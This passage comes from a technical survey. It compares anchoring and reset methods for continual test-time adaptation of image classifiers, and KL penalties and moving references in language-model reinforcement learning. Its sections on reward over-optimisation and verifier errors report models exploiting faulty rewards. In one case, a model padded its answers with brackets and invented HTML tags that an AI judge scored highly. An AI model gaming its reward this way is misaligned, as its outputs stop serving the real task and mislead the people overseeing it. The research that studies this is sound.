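The penalty seems to make EATA less adaptive on CIN-C, where ETA beat it by two points. Press and colleagues attribute this to EATA having to adapt to new images while staying near the source weights. But the effect depends on the penalty's strength. With β at 100, EATA beat ETA by 2.9 points on the same test, so a mild penalty helped even on a short stream. Press and colleagues had chosen 100 because it gave the best accuracy on a short stream of four other corruptions. Over the three levels of CCC, however, EATA averaged 29.3% with this setting, compared with 30.8% with the standard one. An engineer who tunes the penalty on a short test may therefore make it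 too weak for a long one.

The penalty also worked less well on some kinds of network. On CCC-Medium, EATA beat the frozen model on eight of nine networks. The exception was a vision transformer, which scored 38.5% with EATA and 42.0% when frozen, although EATA had raised its score on CIN-C from 40.1% to 44.4%. On CCC-Hard, EATA beat the frozen model on six networks but did worse on the other three, which were the only transformers in the study.

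Strengthening the penalty by raising β to 3,000 cut the transformer's accuracy on CCC-Medium to 27.8%, and raising it to 4,000 cut accuracy to 16.5%. In principle, a very strong penalty should hold the weights at their source values and give the frozen model's 42.0%. One possible explanation, inferred from the formula and not measured, is that the updates overshoot. With learning rate η, the penalty moves a weight back by 2ηβF times its distance from the source value. If that factor exceeds 2, the weight passes its source value and ends up further from it than before. At the study's learning rate of 0.00025 and a β of 4,000, this would happen under plain gradient descent to any weight with a Fisher value above 1.

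### Why the two studies disagree on CCC-Hard

EATA scored 8.7% on CCC-Hard in the first study but only 0.82% in the rerun, which was below the frozen model. Chance variation cannot explain the gap, because the standard deviation was under one point in both studies. EATA also did better in the rerun on the other three tests, by as much as six points on CIN-C. A weaker Fisher penalty could produce this pattern. When Press and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight, β, to 100, accuracy also rose on CIN-C and fell on CCC-Hard.

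The pull also depends on the images used to compute the Fisher values, so it could differ even at the same β. The official EATA code uses clean ImageNet validation images. Press and colleagues objected that a test-time adaptation method should have no access to such data, and used the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream instead. A model is usually less certain about corrupted images, and uncertainty raises the Fisher values. For a pseudo-label with probability p, the log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − p as the score of that class rises. The rate is 0.03 for a 97% prediction and 0.4 for a 60% prediction. Squared, as in the Fisher values, the second rate is nearly 180 times as large as the first. Corrupted images could therefore make the pull much stronger.

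If the rerun computed the Fisher values from clean images, as the official code does, a weaker penalty would account for much of the difference in EATA's scores. It cannot account for all of it, because ETA has no Fisher penalty and its accuracy on CCC-Medium still differed, at 1.1% in one study and 19.0% in the other. Lim and colleagues ran all the methods in a shared code base, so other implementation details probably matter too. Until someone varies the source of the Fisher values alone, EATA's stability on the hardest streams remains uncertain.

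### PETAL: choosing which weights to restore

CoTTA restores weights at random. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (Brahma and Rai, 2022) proposed PETAL, which uses Fisher values to choose which weights to restore. After each update, PETAL computes each weight's Fisher value by squaring the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. It then resets the 3% of weights with the lowest Fisher values to what they were in the source model.

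EATA calculates Fisher values before adaptation to find the weights that mattered to the source model, and holds those weights in place. PETAL instead recalculates Fisher values on every batch to find weights that matter little to the current images, and resets those. This lets PETAL keep recent learning that still affects its output. But a wrong pseudo-label can also produce large derivatives, so PETAL may fail to reset the weights that the error is changing most.

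PETAL also penalizes weights for moving away from their source values. The penalty is stronger for weights that varied little during the original training. Engineers must record this variation while they train the source model, so they cannot apply the full method if they have only the finished model.

The table separates the two additions. It gives error rates for one pass through the 15 corruptions.

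| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.29% | 32.48% |
| PETAL with random restoration | 16.16% | 31.62% |
| PETAL with Fisher restoration | 15.95% | 31.46% |

Choosing weights by their Fisher values did better than choosing them at random by about 0.2 points on each of the two test streams. Both streams are short, so the results give little evidence about whether choosing by Fisher value prevents slow collapse.

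### PeTTA: a pull that grows with the drift

EATA's β stays fixed however far the model drifts. Hoang and colleagues designed PeTTA to strengthen the pull as the model moves away from the source. PeTTA measures this movement in the network's features, the internal numbers that the final layer turns into class probabilities. It keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and compares it with the source model's average for the same class. The result is a divergence score γ, which is 0 if the averages match and approaches 1 as they separate. The score changes two settings:

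λ_t = γ_t λ_0

α_t = (1 − γ_t) α_0

λ is the strength of the pull on the student's weights, and α is the student's share in each update of the teacher's weights. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the pull becomes eight times as strong and the teacher moves 4.5 times more slowly. PeTTA also has an output anchor, a loss that keeps the student's class probabilities close to those of the source model. PeTTA needs a small sample of source data to calculate the original feature averages.

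Hoang and colleagues tested each part on streams that repeated the same corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class often arriving together. The figures are average errors over all 20 passes.

| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| Neither pull nor output anchor | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed pull | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Growing pull | 27.1% | 92.7% |
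| Growing pull and slowing teacher | 23.9% | 75.7% |
| Output anchor only | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 60.5% |

A fixed pull on the weights had almost no effect on either stream. Letting it grow helped greatly on CIFAR-10-C but not on ImageNet-C, where the output anchor and the slowing teacher accounted for most of the improvement. The full method's error on ImageNet-C fell from 65.3% on the first pass to 60.2% on the last. EATA's error started lower, at 60.4%, but rose to 99.0% by the last pass.

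Adding Fisher values to PeTTA's pull lowered the error in three of eight comparisons and raised it in five, across four datasets and two ways of measuring distance. The largest change was on ImageNet-C, where the error rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Protecting the important weights may therefore add little once a method has other ways to limit drift.

PeTTA gains stability by adapting more slowly. In the 2026 comparison, it scored higher than the frozen model at every level of CCC, with 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0%, but it trailed EATA by 13 points on CCC-Easy and 17 points on CCC-Medium. On CIN-C, PeTTA scored 31.6% and EATA scored 47.8%.

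### Important weights and correct labels

In elastic weight consolidation, the weights that the penalty leaves free can learn from correct labels for task B, but in EATA they can learn the model's own mistakes. In the earlier example, a push of a given size moves the second weight two units whether the label behind it is right or wrong.

Press and colleagues let worse labels reach the free weights by raising EATA's entropy threshold from 40% to 70% of the maximum, which admits many more uncertain predictions. Accuracy fell almost to chance at all three levels of CCC, and the penalty could not compensate for the weaker filter.

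Distance from the source weights can also be a late sign of trouble. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on CCC-Medium, the weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed. A quadratic penalty is small for small changes, so it may barely resist the harmful ones. PeTTA's divergence score is based on features instead, but it also measures change rather than correctness. A model that has adapted well to a very different scene can score as badly as one that has gone wrong, and PeTTA would then hold back useful learning. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that penalties of this kind cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

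## Keeping a language model's outputs near a reference model: the KL penalty and ProRL

EATA's penalty and PeTTA's main pull both act on a learner's weights, which control its predictions only indirectly. Language-model training usually anchors the outputs instead. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, receives a reward for each, and updates its weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. It learns only from text that it wrote, so the answers it already tends to write limit what it can learn next. The KL penalty discourages its outputs from moving far from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before training began.

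### The objective and its optimum

For a question x, let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. The training objective is:

maximise E_{y~π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y~π}[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

E is the average over the answers the model gives. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the model and the reference π_ref give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they separate. β sets the price of separation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the full form of the optimum used in the earlier 60/40 example:

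π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The reward therefore multiplies the reference's existing probabilities. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. The table shows how the rewarded answer's probability at the optimum depends on its probability under the reference.

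| β | Reference gives it 10% of the time | Reference gives it once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The rare answer gets more than half the probability only if β is below about 0.109. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. To get there, the model must first produce the rare answer, and it has only a 0.16% chance of doing so in 16 attempts at the question.

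The penalty is also much smaller for losing variety than for doing something new, because the KL formula averages over the model's own answers. If the reference uses ten methods equally often, a model that uses only one of them incurs a penalty of β × log 10, or about 2.3β. A model that always gives an answer the reference gives once in 10,000 times incurs a penalty of about 9.2β.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

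Engineers first relied on the penalty when rewards came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Such a network gives some bad answers high scores, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained other reward models on those labels, and then trained language models to maximise the new reward models' scores.

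The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed this curve closely:

true score = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. By this formula, a model that goes about 2.7 times the best distance has lost everything it gained.

Gao and colleagues then found that a stronger KL penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably raise the true score there. The penalty only made the true score level off sooner, which they compared to stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on other training settings. Such a penalty is still useful to engineers who cannot see the true score, but they have to guess the right penalty strength, β, just as they would have to guess when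 to stop.

### ProRL: a penalty with a moving reference

ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is NVIDIA's method for continuing such training for thousands of steps. Its rewards come mostly from verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

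Liu and colleagues kept the KL penalty although other teams had begun to drop it. Those teams argued that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Liu and colleagues replied that this mostly applies to models with no earlier training on worked solutions, whereas their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already reason step by step. They were more worried about entropy collapse, in which a model settles early on a narrow set of answers. This is a problem for their training algorithm, GRPO, because it compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn the same reward.

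They set β to 0.0001. At the optimum, this would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000, so the penalty hardly restricts where training can end, but it can still affect how training gets there. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the penalty pushes on each token (a word or part of one) with a strength of β × (π_ref/π − 1). If the reference gives a token 10,000 times the probability that the current model does, this push is about 1, roughly the size of GRPO's usual reward signal. Even with such a small β, the penalty can therefore resist the loss of tokens whose probability has fallen far below the reference's.

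As the model moves further from a fixed reference, the penalty can outweigh the reward and slow learning. According to the survey, this stall occurs at a few hundred steps. Liu and colleagues responded with a "reference policy reset", in which they copied a recent version of the model into the reference and restarted the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past updates. This reset moves the anchor forward to the learner, whereas the resets defined at the start return the learner to an earlier state.

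ProRL reset the reference model when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Training took eight consecutive runs. The first ended with unstable training and falling scores. After a reset, the second continued to improve with the same settings. During the third, the model began repeating answers without stopping, so the researchers added a penalty for unfinished answers. Later runs doubled the number of attempts per question, with two more resets, and then allowed longer answers.

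NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that the first version of ProRL trained for 2,000 steps and its successor for more than 3,000. The first version used about 16,000 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues report average gains over the starting model of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often lost marks for formatting its answers incorrectly. The validation set also included parts of the final tests, so the researchers chose when to intervene partly based on results from those tests.

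The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, only partly support the penalty. With nothing to prevent it, the variety of answers fell sharply early in training. The small KL penalty reduced the fall, but so did two alternatives without a penalty, including "clip-higher", which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The final recipe combined clip-higher with the penalty, and the ablations do not test whether clip-higher alone would have kept working through all eight runs.

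The evidence for moving the reference has a similar gap. When Liu and colleagues extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped suddenly, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, which could have helped by itself. ProRL v2 moved the reference every 200 to 500 steps without restarting the optimizer and still improved, so the restart is probably not essential.

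### What a moving reference gains and what it locks in

If training reaches the optimum before each move, the effects multiply. After i rounds:

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) e^(i × r(x, y)/β)

With β at 1 and a fixed reference, the probability of the one-in-10,000 answer from the first table stays at 0.03%. Moving the reference after every round restores the model's ability to adapt, and the probability rises to 1.5% after five rounds, 69% after ten and 99.7% after fifteen.

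Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a moving reference with fixed values of β on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a learned reward for training and a stronger reward model as the judge. No fixed β matched the moving reference, even though dividing β by i would give the same optimum in one round. The table shows how often the judge scored each model's summary higher than the reference summary.

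| Model | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model became more accurate late in each round, as the updates grew smaller. They suggest that long rounds steer the model toward answers that the reward model judges more reliably. On AlpacaFarm, however, a broader test of instruction following, the moving reference did slightly better than the fixed one on one of three model sizes and worse on the other two.

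Huang, Jiang and colleagues give another reason the route matters, which applies even when the reward is perfect. Suppose that out of every six attempts, a model gives the best answer (reward 1) once, a slightly worse answer (0.95) four times and a useless answer (0) once. An ordinary update changes each answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.8 here. The best answer's score rises by 0.033 units and the slightly worse answer's by 0.1, so the best answer's share falls even though the average reward improves.

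Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that in some cases this can make the best answer extremely rare and slow further learning enormously. A penalty toward the original model does not prevent it, because the penalty must be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after most of the damage has happened. With a moving reference, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. After T rounds, the remaining shortfall in reward is at most β log(2C)/T, where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best answer. The guarantee requires each round to get very close to its own optimum. The proofs that practical algorithms can do this with a manageable number of updates assume a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed.

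These guarantees concern the reward the model receives, so they do not protect it from a faulty reward. Suppose a bug in a verifier gives full marks to a wrong answer that the original model gives 1% of the time. With β at 0.2, training can raise that probability to 60%. Engineers then discover the bug and remove the question from training. A penalty toward the original model pulls the probability back toward 1%, but if the reference moved while the bug was active, the penalty now holds it at 60%. Training with correct rewards could still fix the error, but the penalty would resist the change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that, in general, a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction, and that it keeps exploitation of the verifier rare only if the reference rarely exploits it.

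NVIDIA's account of ProRL v2 mentions two choices for the new reference model: the current model and the best checkpoint so far. The best checkpoint is safer because engineers choose it by testing on held-out problems, which brings in fresh ground truth. But a mathematics test could miss errors that appear only in other kinds of answers.

### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, drops the penalty as unnecessary because a model has to change a great deal to learn long chains of reasoning. The penalty suits training on human preferences, where engineers want to adjust the model's behaviour without changing it too much. DAPO also replaces the learned reward with a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, which removes much of the opportunity for over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the later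 models trained without the penalty, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability.

Their own experiments show how much the choice depends on the reward. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from either fixed rules or a small language model acting as a judge. The figures are accuracies on new problems.

| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
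|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When fixed rules scored the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and made little difference to the larger model's. When the judge scored them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. The smaller model, also without the penalty, filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. The paper's alternative, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from a reference model, beat training with or without the KL penalty in all four cases.

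Rule-based verifiers also make mistakes, and the KL penalty does not necessarily help. In their survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when training includes the penalty.

Recipes without the KL penalty usually limit each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion since the model wrote the answer, the reward stops pushing it further in that direction. Clipping anchors the model to a very recent version of itself, which slows its change but does not limit how far it can eventually move.

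### Evidence from long runs

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model as ProRL with clip-higher but no KL penalty or resets, and kept all settings fixed for 4,380 steps. The reward rose steadily and the variety of answers remained stable. JustRL averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 53.08% for ProRL v2, and used about half the computation. The same settings also worked for 3,440 steps on a second model. This is good evidence against Liu and colleagues' view that a model that can already reason needs the penalty for stable training. The accuracy comparison favours JustRL, because it trained only on mathematics while ProRL divided its training among five domains.

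NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains also shrank after thousands of training steps, and that the model stagnated or even began to get worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, greatly increased the number of attempts per question.

Removing the penalty is not always safe, even with a correct verifier. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using DAPO. Its reward on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on the separate AIME 2024 competition test peaked and then fell. They restarted from the peak, used that version as the reference, and tried several penalties. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a β of 1 prevented it by almost stopping learning. Anchoring to the original model instead made performance fall quickly.

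They trace the failure to the lopsided penalty described earlier, which let the model drop most of the reference's methods with little penalty. ARMOR adds one correct answer from the reference to each training group of answers. This keeps older methods in the training data and, combined with a change to the objective, prevented the decline. ARMOR can also periodically update its reference so that a fixed anchor does not limit progress.

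Clipping matters more in some training setups than in others. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, two runs collapsed within about 180 steps without clipping or the related correction for outdated samples. A strong enough KL penalty could stabilise this kind of training, but in another experiment, on arithmetic puzzles, a penalty of 0.001 did not prevent a collapse at around step 900.

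Stronger penalties can reduce a model's ability. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a β of 0.001 preserved accuracy, but a β of 0.1 lowered it by more than five points compared with training without the penalty. The penalty may be more useful when training deliberately changes the model's habits. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training that gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language. Removing both the KL penalty and the reference reset from the late stages substantially reduced performance, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

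## Returning to the original model at intervals: RDumb and its successors

An anchor acts on every update, so it slows useful learning along with harmful drift. Resetting lets the model learn freely for a while, then discards its changes in one step. The methods below return the learner itself, an image classifier, to its source weights, which ProRL's resets do not.

The simplest of these methods is RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed as a baseline for their CCC benchmark. It trains the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers with the filtered entropy loss of ETA, which is EATA without the penalty. Every 1,000 steps, it resets them all to their source values. With 64 images per batch, it resets once every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a full CCC run. RDumb uses no labels or training data while it runs, and it does not check whether the model has gone wrong.

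Some earlier methods adapted to a single image or batch and restored the source weights before the next one, mainly to avoid overfitting to one image. Tent did worse with these resets than when it ran continually. According to Press and colleagues, nobody had tried resets as a remedy for collapse.

### Why 1,000 steps

RDumb works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On every corruption that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or some 200 steps. Accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset model therefore soon gets close to its best accuracy, and predicts poorly for only a small part of each interval.

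To choose the interval, the researchers repeated four corruptions, in every possible order, until the model had seen 750,000 images.

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Resetting too often reduces accuracy more than resetting too rarely. With a reset every 125 steps, the model returns to the source before it reaches its peak, and accuracy is 4.6 points below the best. Doubling the interval from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. However, the best interval depends on the loss and the data, and finding it requires labelled images.

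### Results against earlier methods

The table gives accuracies from the original study. CIN-3DCC is a test similar to CIN-C, but its corruptions depend on the distances between objects in a scene.

| | CIN-C | CIN-3DCC | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 18.0% | 31.5% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 37.6% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.23% |
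| EATA | 41.8% | 43.6% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb differs from ETA only in its resets, which raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% to 38.9%. This is very strong evidence that resets can stop accumulated errors from ruining a model. The evidence that RDumb beats EATA is weaker. RDumb leads by 3.5 points on CCC-Medium, but by only about one point on CCC-Easy and CCC-Hard, which is no more than the variation between runs.

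Resets also worked on more kinds of network. On CCC-Medium, RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine networks and trailed by less than half a point on the other two. The vision transformer that EATA had pushed below its frozen accuracy of 42.0% reached 50.2% with RDumb. Results on CCC-Hard were more mixed. RDumb beat EATA on five networks and lost on four, and one transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen. A model that is reset can therefore do worse than the frozen model if adaptation harms it early enough in each interval.

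RDumb also remained stable with worse training signals. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold to 70% of the maximum, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, but RDumb did not collapse.

### Resetting compared with a continuous pull

Press and colleagues argue that EATA's penalty slows its learning and that resets avoid this slowdown. A simplified calculation shows the drawbacks of each approach. In the earlier example of a scratched lens, training closes 1% of the gap between a weight and its new best value at each step. The first column of the table below gives the weight's average progress toward that value. The second gives its average drift if wrong labels push it by an amount u at every step, and the third gives its average drift if that push also grows by 0.2% of the distance the weight has already moved.

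| | Progress toward the best value | Drift, steady push | Drift, growing push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of 1% per step | 0.50 | 99u | 123u |
| Pull of 0.1% per step | 0.91 | 999u | No limit |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 500u | 1,100u |

Resetting allows almost as much useful learning as the weak pull. It also limits drift, even when the drift reinforces itself, because no error lasts longer than the interval between resets. A strong pull limits drift more tightly but loses half of the adaptation. The calculation leaves out the sudden loss of accuracy after a reset, and a network could still fail between resets if its errors grew fast enough.

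The experiments do not show that resetting is generally better than using a penalty. On the short stream used to choose RDumb's interval, EATA with a milder penalty scored 47.1%, slightly more than RDumb's 46.7%. In the 2026 rerun by Lim and colleagues, ETA with RDumb's resets scored 49.5% on CCC-Easy and 39.4% on CCC-Medium, while EATA scored 49.5% and 39.2%. The difference was large only on CCC-Hard, where the resets scored 9.8% and the penalty 0.8%. Using both gave 50.0%, 39.9% and 11.1%, better than either alone at every level. The penalty limits the damage that builds up between resets, and each reset then removes what has built up.

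### What a full reset throws away

Lim and colleagues measured the immediate effect of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with accuracy over the ten batches after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the others raised it by an average of 4.3. Averaged over all resets, accuracy therefore fell by about two points, which the model had to recover during the next interval. When a reset lowered accuracy, recovery took 214 batches on average, about a fifth of the interval.

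These figures also show why a single reset interval is a compromise. Where accuracy rose immediately after a reset, the model had already become worse than the source weights, so the reset probably came too late. Where accuracy fell, the reset had replaced a model that was still working well.

A full reset also erases what the model has learned about conditions that will return. Lim and colleagues ran ROID, which continually averages its weights with the source model's, through four difficult corruptions 20 times. Its accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last. With RDumb's resets, it started at 35.6% and finished at 35.8%. The resets came about every three passes, so nothing learned in the early passes could help in the later ones.

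### ASR: choosing when and where to reset

Lim and colleagues designed ASR (Adaptive and Selective Reset) to reset only when collapse seems near and to restore only part of the network. Like RDumb, it can be added to other adaptation methods.

ASR first measures how concentrated the model's predictions are. It averages the scores that the network gives each class over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p̂, and calculates:

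C_t = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is the entropy formula without its minus sign. For 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9, when the probability is spread evenly, to 0, when one class has all of it. Across a batch, a healthy model is confident about many classes and a collapsed one about only a few, so this measure can reveal a collapse that the entropy of single images would miss. On CCC-Hard, its correlation with ETA's accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. When the researchers converted each image's scores into probabilities before averaging them, instead of after, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%.

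Next, ASR compares C_t with a running average of its earlier values:

m_t = μ m_{t−1} + (1 − μ) C_t

ASR resets as soon as C_t exceeds the average m_{t−1}. For a ResNet-50, the average starts at −6.2, high enough to give the model time to adapt, and returns to that value after each reset. ASR updates the average only while C_t is at or below it, so the average cannot rise between resets, and a slow collapse cannot raise the threshold.

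The size of the excess then determines how much of the network to restore:

share of layers reset = 0.5 + 20 × (C_t − m_{t−1}), up to a maximum of 1

An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets them all. ASR starts with the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt those first. Average accuracy over the three levels of CCC was 35.4% when every reset covered all the layers, 37.9% when it covered half of them, and 38.3% with the variable share. Most of the benefit of a partial reset thus comes from keeping the adaptation in the half of the network nearest the input.

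Finally, ASR tries to recover useful learning that the reset erased. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ_i F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

The formula resembles EATA's, but θ̄ is an average of the model's own adapted weights, whereas EATA uses the source weights. F̄ is the matching average of the Fisher values. Between resets, ASR weights every step equally. At a reset, it updates a longer-running average to 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the average since the last reset.

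The equal weighting is a precaution, since the weights just before a reset are the most likely to be corrupted. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets on the four repeated corruptions, the accuracy of ETA with ASR fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, well below the 35.9% that ETA reached without resets. Part of that loss may come from the model spending longer in a damaged state, but the result shows that the recovery step depends on triggering resets promptly. Unlike a full reset, ASR doesn't guarantee that all earlier errors are removed, because they can survive in the layers it doesn't reset and in the averages it learns from.

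ASR also runs the source model on every batch and measures how often its predictions differ from the adapted model's. When they differ more often, ASR strengthens the recovery penalty and updates the running average more slowly. Small changes to ASR's settings made little difference, but reversing the rule for the average, so that it updated faster as differences increased, cut accuracy on CCC-Hard from 21.4% to 4.1%.

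The table gives accuracies on CCC for three base methods, alone and combined with each of three additions. ReservoirTTA keeps several adapted models.

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA alone | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA + RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA + ReservoirTTA | 48.9% | 42.0% | 1.2% |
| ETA + ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| EATA alone | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
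| EATA + RDumb | 50.0% | 39.9% | 11.1% |
| EATA + ReservoirTTA | 51.5% | 42.0% | 7.6% |
| EATA + ASR | 50.4% | 40.8% | 16.2% |
| ROID alone | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID + RDumb | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID + ReservoirTTA | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID + ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Adding RDumb's resets to ROID raised the score only on CCC-Hard and slightly lowered it at the easier levels. Adding ASR raised the score at all three levels and nearly doubled it on CCC-Hard. ASR also preserved more of what the model had learned. On the four repeated corruptions, the score of ROID with ASR rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last. When the score dropped after an ASR reset, it fell by 2.5 points on average and recovered in 32 batches.

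ASR's timing and its partial resets both improve accuracy. Replacing its trigger with a reset every 20,000 steps lowered average accuracy over the three levels from 38.3% to 35.9%, and keeping the trigger but resetting every layer lowered it to 35.4%. Resetting at a fixed interval of 1,000 steps gave only 7.7%, so an interval that suits ETA can work very badly in another method. The recovery penalty added only about half a point on average, and just over one point on CCC-Hard.

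The comparison somewhat favours ASR, because Lim and colleagues chose its settings using part of one CCC-Hard stream, while RDumb's interval came from a separate set of corruptions. ASR was also slower with ROID, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125 for RDumb.

### Unpredictable changes and unnecessary resets

Corruptions in CCC change at a regular pace, which could favor a method that resets at regular intervals. Lim and colleagues therefore built a version in which each corruption lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. They tested one ordering of the corruptions at the hard level.

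| | Regular changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| ROID + RDumb | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| ROID + ASR | 21.2% | 21.6% |

RDumb's resets went from clearly helping to slightly hurting. The researchers conclude that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are difficult and unpredictable. But RDumb's accuracy rose by two points on the random stream. It fell behind because ROID without resets improved by almost seven points, so the result is better evidence of when ROID needs resets than of a failure of RDumb. ETA still needed resets badly, scoring 1.8% alone, 11.9% with RDumb and 17.6% with ASR.

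An adaptive trigger can also reset a healthy model by mistake, because a batch that happens to contain only a few kinds of object produces concentrated predictions. Lim and colleagues checked for such false alarms using a batch with equal numbers of images from each class, where concentrated predictions must come from the model. When they lowered the threshold to allow more unnecessary resets, accuracy improved. Their explanation is that a lopsided batch would push the model toward a few classes, and a reset interrupts that push whether or not the model has begun to collapse.

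This test used one stream of the older ImageNet corruptions, with ROID as the base. It shows that a trigger can be useful without accurately detecting collapse. Resets can still hurt performance, since RDumb lost 4.6 points when it reset every 125 steps.

### Other signals for a reset

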